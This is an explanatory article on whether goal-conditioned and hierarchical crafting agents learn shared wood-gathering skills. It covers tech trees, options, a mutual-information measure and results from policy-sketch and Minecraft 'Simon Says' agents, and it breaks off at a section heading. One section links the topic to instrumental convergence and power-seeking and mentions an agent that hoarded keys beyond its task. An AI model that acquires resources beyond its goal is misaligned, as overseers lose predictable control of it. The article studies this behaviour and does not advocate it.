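# Shared gathering skills in goal-conditioned and hierarchical crafting agents

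## What a shared gathering skill is and how one could be detected

A crafting world is a simulated environment, usually a video game or a simplified version of one, in which a player collects raw materials and turns them into tools, buildings and other items. Artificial intelligence researchers train agents in such worlds because long tasks there break up into short ones that recur. Nearly everything a player can make starts from the same few materials, so an agent that trains on many goals could learn a single way of getting wood and use it for everything made from wood. Here, a gathering skill is behaviour that finds a raw material and puts it in the inventory (the stock of items the agent carries). The skill is shared if the agent uses it for several goals.

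### Crafting worlds and their tech trees

The items in a crafting world depend on one another in a fixed order, called the tech tree. In Minecraft, the best-known of these worlds, the player first hits a tree to get a log, turns the log into planks, and uses planks to make sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks. The player cannot skip any of these steps. *SEIHAI* (2021), a paper about an agent for a Minecraft competition, gives the example of cobblestone, which a player cannot mine before crafting the wooden pickaxe. With stone, the player can make better pickaxes and go on to get iron and eventually diamonds.

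Minecraft is a three-dimensional game, seen in first person, in which players can dig out or place the blocks that make up the landscape. The game sets no objective, so players choose their own. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) presents more than 500 hours of recorded human play and describes a hierarchy of 371 items, in which wood is a prerequisite for all tools. For three of the goals in the collection, it also reports how often players obtained one item directly before another. People who were after a diamond got wood, torches and iron ore on the way. People who were after an iron pickaxe needed all of these as well, and people who were after cooked meat used only some of them. Human players therefore reuse some of the same gathering steps for different goals, but these counts don't show whether a trained network does.

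Wood is also hard enough to collect that an agent should benefit from learning the skill once instead of rediscovering it for every wooden item. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had their agents play through the same mouse and keyboard controls people use, at 20 frames per second. An agent already facing a tree must then attack 60 times in a row to get one log, and they put a random policy's chance of doing this at one in $2^{60}$.

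Because Minecraft is slow to run, much of the research uses similar but simpler games. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional world of 64 by 64 cells that the agent sees from above. Each episode, or complete run of the game, has a new map. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters as well as craft. Crafter has 22 achievements, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. The tech tree is a compressed version of Minecraft's. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. Hafner listed discovering reusable skills among the research problems that Crafter poses, and gave collecting common materials as an example.

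*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster, and Craftax, a harder extension with nine floors and 65 achievements. On Craftax-Classic, a standard learning algorithm reached about 90 per cent of the maximum reward in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This speed lets a researcher train the same kind of agent many times with different sets of goals, which a careful study of shared gathering would need.

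### Policies, goals and options

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it observes, and today it is usually a neural network. Formally, it assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a description of the current goal as input, so a single network can act differently for "make planks" and "make sticks". Such a policy is a probability distribution $\pi(A \mid S, G)$ over actions $A$, given the state $S$ and the goal $G$.

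A flat agent has one network and no separate sub-policies. In a hierarchical agent, a higher level chooses among sub-policies and a lower level carries them out. The usual way to make this exact comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They defined an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
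- $\pi$ is the policy that picks actions while the option runs.
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

For a get-wood option, $I$ could be every state from which the agent can reach a tree. The policy $\pi$ would walk to the tree and hit it, and $\beta$ would be 1 once a log is in the inventory and 0 before that. When the option stops, a policy over options picks the next one, such as one for carrying the log to a workbench. Options can also call other options. Evans and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* that any improvement to a skill then immediately reaches every higher-level skill that calls it. For example, an agent that finds a quicker way to chop trees while practising making sticks also gets quicker at making planks.

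Flat and hierarchical agents are built differently, but the difference may not show in their behaviour. Sutton and colleagues observed that any policy over options determines a policy over single actions, though that policy may depend on which option is running. Someone who watches only an agent's moves cannot tell whether a get-wood option produced its walk to the tree. In a hierarchical agent, one can look up which goals call the option. A flat agent keeps no such list, so evidence of a shared skill has to come from its behaviour across many goals or from inside its network.

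### Three tests

The question is of interest beyond games because of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost any final goal. Bostrom mainly had in mind an extremely intelligent agent that works out for itself what it needs. In a crafting world, researchers can look for a learned counterpart in a much simpler agent, with wood as the resource that helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis joins two claims that need separate support, that certain things would be useful for many goals and that agents are likely to pursue them. The tech tree in a crafting world guarantees that wood is useful, but only an experiment can show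 whether a given agent pursues it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds the thesis at least partly true of power, but doubts that it predicts much for someone who knows nothing substantive about the agent's final goals. This is less of a concern in a crafting world because the experimenter sets the goals.

To say that an agent "has learned to gather wood" could mean several things, and three tests pull them apart.

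Reuse means that the same gathering skill serves several goals. In a hierarchical agent, this is easy to check by looking at whether the same sub-policy runs for planks, sticks and a bed. With a flat agent, one can train on some goals that need wood, add another, and test whether the agent gets wood for the new goal without having to learn how again. If it does, that would be indirect evidence of reuse.

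Gathering is unprompted when an agent that has received only the final goal starts to gather what that goal needs. A demonstration of the whole task counts as a prompt, and so, in effect, does a reward for the wood itself. In Crafter, collecting wood is one of the achievements that earn a point. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) sets the main task of obtaining a diamond from an empty inventory, and the agent also receives smaller rewards for prerequisite items along the way. An agent that chops trees under such a scheme may be doing so because it is rewarded for logs. A test for unprompted gathering should therefore reward only the finished item.

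Goal-independent gathering means that the agent gathers even when its current goal does not require it. The experimenter can set a goal that needs no wood, or fill the inventory with wood beforehand, and count how many logs the agent still picks up. The test should allow for some accidental gathering, since an agent may have to cut through a tree to get past it. Thorstad discusses an agent that showed similar behaviour outside crafting worlds. It had trained on a game of opening chests with keys, and in levels with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. That agent had only one task, so its excess gathering did not involve reusing a skill across goals.

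An agent can also pass the reuse test but fail the unprompted gathering test. One example is the agent that Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) trained in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*. Its tasks include making planks and making sticks. It starts both with the same get-wood sub-policy, then takes the wood to a different crafting station for each. But in the main experiment, every task comes with a sketch, a short list of named steps, and "get wood" is on the list for both tasks. The agent therefore has to learn how to get wood, but doesn't have to discover that it needs wood.

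An agent can reuse a gathering skill across goals and still gather only when its goal requires it. Suppose an agent has three goals: to make planks, to make sticks and to drink from a lake. It uses the same gathering skill for planks and sticks, but when its goal is to drink, it walks past the trees to the water and picks up nothing. This agent reuses the skill whenever it is useful, and even gathers without being told to, but it has no tendency to acquire wood for its own sake. Most people would call it well trained. They couldn't tell from its reuse of the skill alone whether it hoards wood.

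### Measuring how much the goal matters

There is a way to put a number on part of this. If gathering is common to many goals, then while the agent gathers, its actions should hardly depend on which goal it has. The quantity that captures this is the conditional mutual information between action and goal given the state, $I(A;G \mid S)$. In plain terms it is the amount, in bits, that knowledge of the goal adds to a prediction of the agent's next action, for an observer who already sees the state. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, write it as

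$$I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \pi(A \mid S,G) \,\|\, \pi_0(A \mid S) \big) \right], \qquad \pi_0(A \mid S) = \sum_g p(g)\, \pi(A \mid S, g).$$

Here $p(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $\pi_0$ is the agent's behaviour averaged over all its goals. Goyal and colleagues call $\pi_0$ the default policy, meaning what the agent might do if it knew nothing about its goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the agent's behaviour for one goal departs from that default. If the agent always takes the same action for a given goal and state, the divergence is $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is that action's probability under the default policy.

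Now suppose planks and sticks are equally likely goals, and both need wood. The agent makes planks at a toolshed and sticks at a workbench, which lie in opposite directions from the trees. Before the agent has any wood, it walks toward the nearest tree whichever goal it has. The default policy therefore also walks toward the tree, with probability 1, and the measure is $\log_2(1/1) = 0$ bits. Learning the goal at this point would not help an observer predict the next step.

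Once the log is in the inventory, the agent turns toward the toolshed if the goal is planks and toward the workbench if the goal is sticks. The default policy gives each direction a probability of one half, so the divergence for either goal is $\log_2(1/\tfrac{1}{2}) = 1$ bit. The average is therefore also 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely goals. If the two stations lay in the same direction, the measure would stay at 0 until the paths separated, then rise to 1 bit.

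The formula weights each goal by its probability at the start of the episode, which is right for these two states because the agent reaches them equally often under both goals. But only an agent that is making planks reaches a state halfway to the toolshed, so that state already reveals the goal. The exact conditional measure, which weights each goal by its probability given the state, is therefore again 0 there.

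Goyal and colleagues call the places where the agent departs from its default behaviour decision states. In their example, a T-shaped maze with the start at the foot and a possible goal at either end of the bar, only the junction is a decision state. They also used the measure in training. Their system, InfoBot, loses reward in proportion to it, so the agent learns to behave the same way for all goals except where acting differently earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. They tested this on finding an object in a grid of nine rooms. After training in small rooms, InfoBot succeeded in 81 per cent of trials in larger rooms and 61 per cent in the largest, compared with 56 and 36 per cent for an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. The same network without the penalty succeeded in only 44 and 24 per cent, so the gain came from the penalty, not the architecture.

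These navigation tasks involved no gathering, but they show that a default shared across goals can be useful when the surroundings change. In a second set of experiments, Goyal and colleagues gave a new agent a bonus for visiting decision states. In five-room mazes, the agent reached the goal 85 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the best of the other exploration methods they tried. When the goals are planks and sticks, the decision state is the moment when the agent first holds wood, so the same bonus would in effect reward gathering.

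A reading of 0 bits means little unless the agent goes on to complete both tasks, because an agent that ignored its goal and wandered about would also score 0 bits. The reading also describes only behaviour. Suppose two separate networks, one for planks and one for sticks, had each learned to walk to the nearest tree. Together they would score 0 bits before collecting the wood, even though they share no skill.

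Adding the lake as a third, equally likely goal means the same measure can help detect goal-independent gathering. If the lake lies away from the trees, an agent that gathers only when it needs to will start toward the trees for planks or sticks and toward the lake for a drink. The default policy then heads for the trees with probability two thirds and the lake with probability one third, and the measure at the start is about 0.92 bits. An agent that fetches wood first whatever its goal would score 0 in the same state. A score of 0 is therefore a sign of surplus gathering only when some goals don't need wood. When every goal needs wood, a sensible agent should also score 0, so a study limited to such goals cannot distinguish the two agents.

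### Who decided

The tests and the measure describe what an agent does but not where the behaviour came from, which matters a good deal for any comparison with instrumental convergence. For every system, it is therefore worth asking whether the designer, the training data or the learning process determined that gathering was needed, and which of them determined that the skill would be shared.

With policy sketches, the designer decides both that a task starts with "get wood" and that other tasks share this skill, since every sketch that contains the name uses the same sub-policy. In InfoBot, the agent learns which behaviour its goals have in common, but it does so under a penalty that the designer added for that purpose.

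An agent may also gather because of its training data. Baker and colleagues trained a basic model to imitate players from some 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. The model receives no goal, yet it chops trees and crafts planks. The players had reasons for wanting wood, and the model reproduces what they did, so its gathering does not show that it discovered for itself what wood is useful for.

An agent has the most to learn for itself when it is a single flat network that receives many goals, is rewarded only for the finished item, and has no list of steps or demonstration to follow. Even then, the designer chooses the goals, and this choice can affect what the agent gathers. If nine out of ten goals need wood, walking to the nearest tree is a good first move even for a network that has not yet learned to use its goal input. The habit may owe as much to the proportion of goals that need wood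 as to anything the agent has learned about gathering wood as a means to an end. An experimenter could check by lowering that proportion, retraining the agent, and comparing how many logs it collects.

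## Policy sketches: one "get wood" module for eight of ten tasks

In the crafting experiments that Andreas and colleagues published in 2017, eight of the ten tasks use the same small neural network to get wood. The researchers built this sharing in, but the agent had to learn what behaviour the name "get wood" should stand for and when that behaviour is finished. Agents have improved a great deal since, and these results are now mainly of historical interest. They are still a good place to start, because the agent has few parts and readers can follow how different goals come to train a single gathering skill.

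### Ten tasks and eight names

The world is a small two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. *Exploring with Sticky Mittens* (Dutta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a grid of 12 by 12 cells that contain raw materials, crafting stations, and obstacles such as water and stone. The agent can move in four directions or apply a USE action to whatever is next to it. USE puts a raw material into the inventory, and at a crafting station, such as a workbench, it turns what the agent carries into something else.

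The names in a task's sketch are arbitrary labels to the agent, so replacing "get wood" with "step A" everywhere would change nothing. The agent earns a reward only for completing the whole task, not for picking up wood, and it gets no signal that a step is over. Some later uses of the same world are less strict. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) uses an enlarged version with 24 tasks, and getting wood is one of them.

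The table shows the ten sketches from Andreas and colleagues. Each name has a column, and numbers mark the order of the steps. To make a bridge, for example, the agent gets iron, then gets wood, then uses the factory. Asterisks mark two tasks that the researchers kept out of training for a later test.

| Task | Get wood | Get iron | Get grass | Use toolshed | Use workbench | Use factory | Use bridge | Use axe |
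|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | 1 | | | 2 | | | | |
| Sticks | 1 | | | | 2 | | | |
| Cloth | | | 1 | | | 2 | | |
| Rope | | | 1 | 2 | | | | |
| Bridge | 2 | 1 | | | | 3 | | |
| Bed* | 1 | | 3 | 2 | 4 | | | |
| Axe* | 1 | 3 | | 4 | 2 | | | |
| Shears | 1 | 3 | | | 2 and 4 | | | |
| Gold | 2 | 1 | | | | 3 | 4 | |
| Gem | 1 | 3 | | 4 | 2 | | | 5 |

"Get wood" occurs in eight of the sketches, "get iron" in five and "get grass" in three. Six tasks begin with "get wood", while the bridge and the gold need iron first and wood second. Only cloth and rope need no wood. The table contains eight distinct subtask names, so the agent has eight networks for all ten tasks.

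### A network without a goal input

Each name has its own network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The network takes a description of the agent's surroundings and outputs a probability for each action. One action, STOP, passes control to the next name in the sketch without affecting the world. Each network is therefore an option as Sutton and colleagues defined it, except that it can start in any state and STOP replaces a separate termination condition.

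The task is not among the network's inputs, so "get wood" behaves the same way whether the agent is making planks or going after a gem. By InfoBot's measure, once an observer knows that "get wood" is running, the goal adds exactly 0 bits of information about the next move. The architecture guarantees this result, whereas in a flat agent it would be an empirical finding.

Leaving the goal out of "get wood" can make the agent walk further than necessary. Suppose one tree is 3 steps west of the agent and another is 4 steps east, with the toolshed 10 steps west and the workbench 10 steps east. An agent that wants planks should take the western tree on its way to the toolshed, and one that wants sticks should take the eastern tree on its way to the workbench. Either trip takes 10 steps. But without the goal as input, the module has to favour the same tree for both tasks. If it favours the western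 tree, the trip for sticks takes 16 steps, and if it favours the eastern tree, the trip for planks takes 18.

The trade-off predates policy sketches. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, describes it in MAXQ, a hierarchical method from 2000. A MAXQ subtask's policy does not depend on the context in which a larger task calls it. This makes the subtask easy to reuse, but the combined policies may be worse than the best policy the hierarchy could express. So a very good agent would not always have a perfectly shared gathering skill. It might share most of the skill but let the goal determine which tree to visit.

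### How eight tasks train one network

Andreas and colleagues trained the networks with a policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely if things went better than expected after it, and less likely if they went worse. For the network that belongs to the name $b$, with weights $\theta_b$, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla_{\theta_b} J = \sum_{\tau} \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_b} \log \pi_b(a_{\tau i} \mid s_{\tau i}) \, \big( q_{\tau i} - c_\tau(s_{\tau i}) \big).$$

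Here $J$ is the expected reward summed over all tasks, with later rewards counting for less. The outer sum runs over the tasks $\tau$. The inner sum runs over the steps at which this network was in control and chose action $a_{\tau i}$ in state $s_{\tau i}$. $q_{\tau i}$ is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect in that episode. The critic, $c_\tau$, is a separate estimate of the discounted reward the agent could expect from that state in that task.

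For "get wood", eight terms of the outer sum can be nonzero. The terms for cloth and rope are zero because those tasks never use this network. If a step toward a tree leads to a finished plank, the update makes that step more likely, and the agent uses the changed weights the next time its goal is a gem. The eight tasks share one set of weights, so no separate step is needed to transfer what the agent learns.

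The formula has one policy for each name but one critic for each task, and an example shows why. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Say the agent typically picks up wood 10 steps before it finishes the planks, but 40 steps before it reaches the gem. With a final reward of 1, the return when it picks up the wood is about 0.39 for planks and 0.016 for the gem. If the two tasks are equally common, a single critic for the "get wood" network would predict about 0.20. Every successful plank run would then look 0.19 better than expected, and every successful gem run 0.19 worse, even if the agent had fetched the wood equally well in both. Giving the critic the state as input would not correct for this, because the state at the start of an episode need not show which task the agent has.

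Such errors cancel out over enough episodes, but they make learning very noisy. With a critic for each task, the agent compares a gem run only with other gem runs. In slides about the work, Andreas and colleagues report an average reward of 0.89 when the baseline depended on the task, and 0.40 when it depended on the sub-policy.

The same example suggests that some of the eight tasks shape the "get wood" module more than others. A gem run can change the weights only a little because the return at the moment of gathering is so small. The plank and stick tasks, where the reward follows soon after the wood, probably account for most of what the module learns.

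An agent that moves at random almost never completes a task whose sketch has four or five names, so it would have nothing to learn from. Andreas and colleagues therefore used a curriculum that starts with the four two-name tasks (planks, sticks, cloth and rope). When the average reward on every task in the pool has passed 0.8, the limit on sketch length rises by one name. This adds the bridge, then the four-name tasks, and finally the gem. The agent practises each task in the pool with a probability proportional to 1 minus that task's average reward, so it practises its worst tasks most often. Both the length limit and the extra practice sped up learning.

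The short tasks probably also explain why the "get wood" network learns to gather wood even though nobody has defined "get wood" for it. In principle, it could stop at once and leave all the work to "use toolshed". But "use toolshed" is also used to make rope, and it has no goal input either. If it started with an empty inventory, nothing would indicate whether it needed wood or grass, and fetching both would waste time. Likewise, "get wood" cannot go on to use the toolshed itself, because half the time the next stop is the workbench. Gathering wood is the part of the work that suits every task with "get wood" in its sketch.

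### Results on familiar and new tasks

Andreas and colleagues compared their modular agent with several others. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent completed the task after training had levelled off. A dash means the test did not apply to that kind of agent.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, sketch given | New tasks, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular (one network per name) | 89 | 77 | 76 |
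| Joint (one flat network for all tasks) | 49 | 1 | – |
| Independent (one flat network per task) | 44 | – | 1 |
| Option-critic (finds its own options) | 47 | – | 42 |

If the "get wood" network had failed, the agent could have completed only cloth and rope, for a score of at most 20 per cent. It scored 89 per cent. If that score is a plain average over the ten tasks, the agent completed the eight that need wood at least 86 per cent of the time. So one set of weights gathered wood for use at three different stations, both with and without iron already in the inventory.

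The joint agent is the most interesting comparison because it is a flat goal-conditioned policy. It received the complete sketch as input, so it had the same information as the modular agent, and it trained on the same curriculum. Yet it completed only 49 per cent of attempts, hardly more than the independent agent, which used a separate network for each task and so could share nothing between them. If training on ten tasks at once had taught the joint agent a good general way of getting wood, it should probably have beaten the independent agent by more. An agent that mastered the five shortest tasks and failed the rest would score about the same, but the published figures are averages and could have other explanations.

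The result shows that training one network on many goals is not enough to make it reuse what they have in common. It doesn't show that flat networks cannot share a gathering skill, because this was a small network from 2017 with ten tasks to learn from.

Andreas and colleagues ran the same comparison outside crafting, in a maze with locked doors and with a simulated four-legged robot on a winding path, where the names are directions such as "north". The modular agent, with its separate networks, performed much better in both.

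For the second test, they left the bed and axe tasks out of training, then gave the modular agent the sketches for both and had it run its networks in the listed order, with no further learning. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the joint agent given the same sketches. This is good evidence that the modular agent's networks had each learned a separable piece of behaviour, because a "get wood" network that had only memorized the first half of a plank-making routine would be of little use in other tasks.

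Of the two new tasks, the bed is the harder test. The sketch for the axe is the first four names in the sketch for the gem, which stayed in the training set, so an agent that can fetch the gem already makes an axe on the way. For the bed, "get grass" has to work after a visit to the toolshed, although it always came first in training. If the 77 per cent is a plain average over the two tasks, the agent must have made the bed in at least 54 per cent of its attempts, even if it never failed with the axe.

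Neither task requires much that is new from "get wood". Both sketches begin with it, as the plank and stick sketches do, and the agent then goes to a station that has followed "get wood" before. The zero-shot result (success on a new task without any practice) is therefore a harder test of "get grass" than of "get wood". A task that requires wood late, after the agent has already crafted something else, would have tested "get wood" better.

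### Finding the steps without a sketch

In their last experiment, Andreas and colleagues took away the sketch, the list of steps that includes getting wood. The agent kept its eight trained networks and had to learn by trial and error which ones to run, and in what order, to make the bed or the axe. It still received a reward only for the finished item. It reached 76 per cent, almost the same as with the sketch.

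This is the closest that policy sketches come to unprompted gathering. The agent was not told that a bed needs wood or rewarded for collecting wood, at this stage or earlier. It learned that wood was needed because only the sequences that began with gathering ended in a bed.

But the search was far easier than it is for an agent without such networks. Eight names in four places give $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences, and an agent that tries them at random will soon find a good one. The independent agent had to find the same result through individual moves, and it succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Including "get wood" among the eight choices was also a strong hint, because the people who wrote the sketches had already decided that gathering wood was a unit worth naming. The agent discovered that this unit was useful for making a bed.

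The option-critic agent, which uses an algorithm by Bacon and Precup, had no such help. It learns a set of options, when to stop each one and which to choose, all from the reward alone. It completed 47 per cent of its attempts on the training tasks and 42 per cent on the new ones. Andreas and colleagues describe the competing agents' rewards on the new tasks as negligible, which fits the scores of 1 per cent but hardly this one. Taken at face value, the 42 per cent suggests that the agent's options transferred fairly well, even if they were not very good. One of them may have been a gathering skill. If so, it would be a more telling case of sharing than anything in the modular agent, because it would have come from training rather than from a list of names. But the comparison covers only success rates, so one would still have to check whether the same option ran whenever the agent needed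 wood.

Dutta and colleagues later trained an agent to use each item before learning how to get it, whereas the 2017 curriculum starts with gathering. At first, the agent can ask for an item and receive it. To get the gem, it starts by learning what to do with an axe it has requested. Then it has to make the axe, but can ask for a stick and iron. Next it has to make the stick, but can ask for wood. It learns to gather wood only at the last stage. The agent learned the gem task in about 13,000 episodes, compared with more than 3 million with the curriculum of Andreas and colleagues.

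The agent fetches wood because it has learned what wood is for, but this may not count as unprompted gathering. Dutta and colleagues limited what the agent could ask for at each stage to things that the task required. When it was learning to make a stick, it could ask only for wood.

### Learning when to call a skill

A sketch fixes the order of the steps, whatever the situation. Other researchers in the same period had the agent learn when to use a skill. In *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016) trained four Deep Skill Networks, each in its own room with its own reward. The skills were walking around obstacles, picking up a block, breaking a door and placing a block. A controller learned to choose at each point between one of these skills and a single ordinary action. In a course of three rooms, with a positive reward only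 at the end, the best version succeeded 94 per cent of the time, while an agent without the skills could not solve the task in comparable training. The controller had to learn to pick up the block in the second room so that it could place it in the third. The experiment shows a skill carried over to a new setting, but not one shared among several goals, because the pickup skill was used only for this course.

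Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let skills call other skills. Their agent, also in Minecraft, follows two-word instructions that pair a verb (find, get, put or stack) with one of six block colours, which makes 24 tasks. It does no crafting, and gathering means only picking up a coloured block. The agent learns the verbs in the order listed, and the policy it has learned by the end of each stage becomes the base policy for the next.

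At stage $k$, with goal $g$, the agent first consults a switch policy, which produces $e = 0$ or $e = 1$. It then acts according to

$$\pi_k(a \mid s, g) = \begin{cases} \pi_{k-1}(a \mid s, g') & \text{if } e = 0, \\ \pi_k^{\text{aug}}(a \mid s, g) & \text{if } e = 1. \end{cases}$$

When $e = 0$, the agent uses the base policy $\pi_{k-1}$, and an instruction policy chooses which earlier task $g'$ the base policy should carry out. When $e = 1$, a new flat network, $\pi_k^{\text{aug}}$, chooses an action directly. For "stack blue", for example, the agent can call "get blue", which calls "find blue" and then takes any further actions it needs. The agent also records which choices followed one another in successful episodes and favors those orders later.

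Unlike a sketch, this arrangement doesn't require the agent to reuse anything, though training encourages it to. At the start of each stage, the agent practises only the old tasks so that it learns to call the base policy. It moves on to new tasks once its average reward has passed 0.9. Shu and colleagues also chose the order of the verbs, and they leave finding a good order automatically to future work.

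In their most striking result, the hierarchical agent kept an old skill while learning a new one that built on it. They trained the agent on "get" in rooms that held only the target block, then tested it in rooms with several blocks. The hierarchical agent picked up the right one 94 per cent of the time, and a flat agent only 29 per cent. In the training rooms, an agent could succeed by picking up whatever it saw, regardless of colour. The flat agent had started from the network that could already find blocks by colour, so its further training probably overwrote that ability. In the hierarchical agent, the ability remained in the base policy, and "get blue" still passed the word "blue" to "find".

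This suggests a way to detect reuse from an agent's behavior. The two agents were equally good in the training rooms, so their success rates there could not show which one was still using its old skill, but the change of surroundings did. A similar test could work for wood. If an agent reuses one gathering skill for planks and sticks, what it has learned about trees while making planks should help it make sticks in places where it has never made them before.

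Shu and colleagues also tested both agents in a larger room, where the differences were smaller. The hierarchical agent succeeded with "get" 65 per cent of the time and the flat agent 45 per cent. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the hierarchical agent's ability to call "find" again if the first attempt fell short. On stacking, which depends most on earlier skills, the hierarchical agent scored 61 per cent in the large room. The flat agent has no stacking score because it had still not learned the full set of tasks after four days of training.

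When the goal is "stack blue", the agent gets no instruction to get a block first and is rewarded only for the stack. But "get blue" was a rewarded task two stages earlier, so the agent had already been rewarded for picking up blocks for their own sake. In this respect, the bed and the axe are clearer examples of unprompted gathering, because Andreas and colleagues never rewarded collecting wood.

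More recent designs need fewer decisions from people. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent for Craftax in which a single goal-conditioned policy can call itself with any goal that it already achieves often enough. The reward depends only on the goal set at the start of the episode. If such an agent used its wood-collecting skill while working toward a pickaxe, there would be no sketch to explain why. A designer can instead write the prerequisite as code, as in *CODE-SHARP* (2026), where a program can call "Collect Wood" when the inventory has no wood.

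### Gathering when the goal needs no wood

None of these experiments tests for goal-independent gathering, and it could hardly occur in the main experiment with sketches. The "get wood" network never runs during cloth or rope because it is not in their sketches. It could pick up several logs before it stops, but each extra step reduces the remaining reward by a tenth, so training discourages this. The agents of Shu and colleagues had more freedom. In one sample episode, the agent skipped "find" because it was already standing in front of the right block. It was therefore not running through its preparations by rote, though a single episode is only an illustration.

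When Andreas and colleagues removed the sketches, the agent could run "get wood" for any purpose. But both held-out tasks need wood, so they can't show whether the agent would gather it unnecessarily. Rope, which doesn't need wood, would have been a better choice. One could train a single higher-level learner without sketches on the eight tasks that need wood, then give it the rope task. It would probably still gather wood at first, because doing so had always helped before. The experiment would measure whether it stops gathering wood once it can make rope reliably, and how many episodes that takes.

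## OpenAI's "Simon Says": one network asked for 107 different items

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a single flat network to fetch 107 different Minecraft items on request, a task they called "Simon Says". The agent had no sketch, no human recordings and no separate sub-policies, so any gathering skill shared across goals had to emerge from training. In Minecraft's tech tree, roughly nine in ten of the items are wood, contain wood or require a tool whose crafting starts with wood, so one good way of getting logs would help with nearly every request.

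### The task

The network receives the request as a one-hot code, a row of numbers with a 1 in the requested item's position and 0 everywhere else. The code for a ladder is as different from the code for planks as it is from the code for a diamond, so the agent has to learn from experience that ladders are related to wood. The names in policy sketches were also arbitrary, but the same name appeared in eight tasks.

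The agent has 1,500 steps, or five minutes of play, to complete each request. It earns a reward of 1 if it gets the item and nothing for partial progress. It then gets a new request in the same world. An episode lasts up to 9,000 steps and ends early if the agent dies or fails two requests in a row. The next episode takes place in a new world, but the agent has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its inventory. In early trials, carrying over the inventory sped up learning slightly because the agent did not always have to gather everything from scratch.

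The carried-over inventory makes it harder to tell whether the agent gathers on request. An agent that makes a ladder when asked may have had the planks already, so its success doesn't prove that it went to a tree because of the request. Carrying items over also gives the agent a good reason to stock up, because wood that is useless for this request may be useful for the next. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so if the discounting continues from one request to the next, a reward 1,500 steps away still counts for 22 per cent of its value.

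The controls were easier than a human player's. The agent could craft an item with a single action, and the program blocked crafting actions that were currently impossible. Another action repeated "attack" for a fixed number of steps, so the agent did not have to choose "attack" as many times in a row to collect a log.

### Why a new request is hard to learn

In the simplest version of the experiment, the researchers picked requests uniformly at random and rewarded only the requested item. The agent learned 17 of the 107 items, then stopped improving. The researchers counted an item as learned if the agent got it in more than 5 per cent of attempts, a generous standard. All 17 were found or made on the surface, such as dirt, saplings and some wooden tools.

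Kanitscheider and colleagues attribute this to two difficulties. First, an agent that receives an unfamiliar code doesn't know which of its existing behaviours would help. It may be able to make a wooden pickaxe, which is most of the work of getting cobblestone, but the code for cobblestone doesn't trigger that behaviour, and the agent may act at random. Second, most accidental successes go unrewarded. If the agent happens to make a furnace, it earns the reward only if the request was for a furnace, which happens about one time in a hundred under uniform sampling.

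The result is poor, but the agent did learn to make wooden tools at least some of the time. When a wooden tool was requested, the agent at this stage was rewarded only for the tool, not for gathering logs. Unless it used leftover planks, this flat agent was gathering logs without being asked to. The other requests helped, since logs, planks and sticks are all among the 107 items and each earned a reward when requested.

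### A reward for collecting anything on the list

To get past 17 items, the researchers added an exploration bonus that ignores the request. The $N$-th copy of any listed item that the agent collects in an episode is worth $0.5^N$. The copy counts only if $N$ exceeds the number of that item the agent has held at any earlier point in the episode, which stops it from earning the bonus by dropping a log and picking it up again. Three logs and one sapling are worth

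$$(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) + 0.5 = 1.375.$$

The researchers multiplied this by 0.05 before adding it to the main reward, so the agent earns about 0.07 for the four items, compared with 1 for fulfilling the request. The halving favours variety because, before scaling, a fourth log adds only 0.0625, while the first copy of a new item adds 0.5. The unscaled total for logs can't exceed 1, however many the agent collects.

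With the bonus, an agent that doesn't understand a request still collects things, and sometimes one of them is the requested item or a prerequisite for it. The table shows how many items the agent learned with this bonus and with two later refinements.

| Training | Items learned | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform requests, no bonus | 17 | Some surface items |
| Uniform requests, fixed bonus | 43 | Nearly all surface items, stone tools, a few iron items |
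| Uniform requests, dynamic bonus | about 70 | All stone items, most iron and redstone items |
| Learning-progress curriculum, dynamic bonus | 82 | Half of the gold items, a few diamond items |

### The agent that kept picking up easy things

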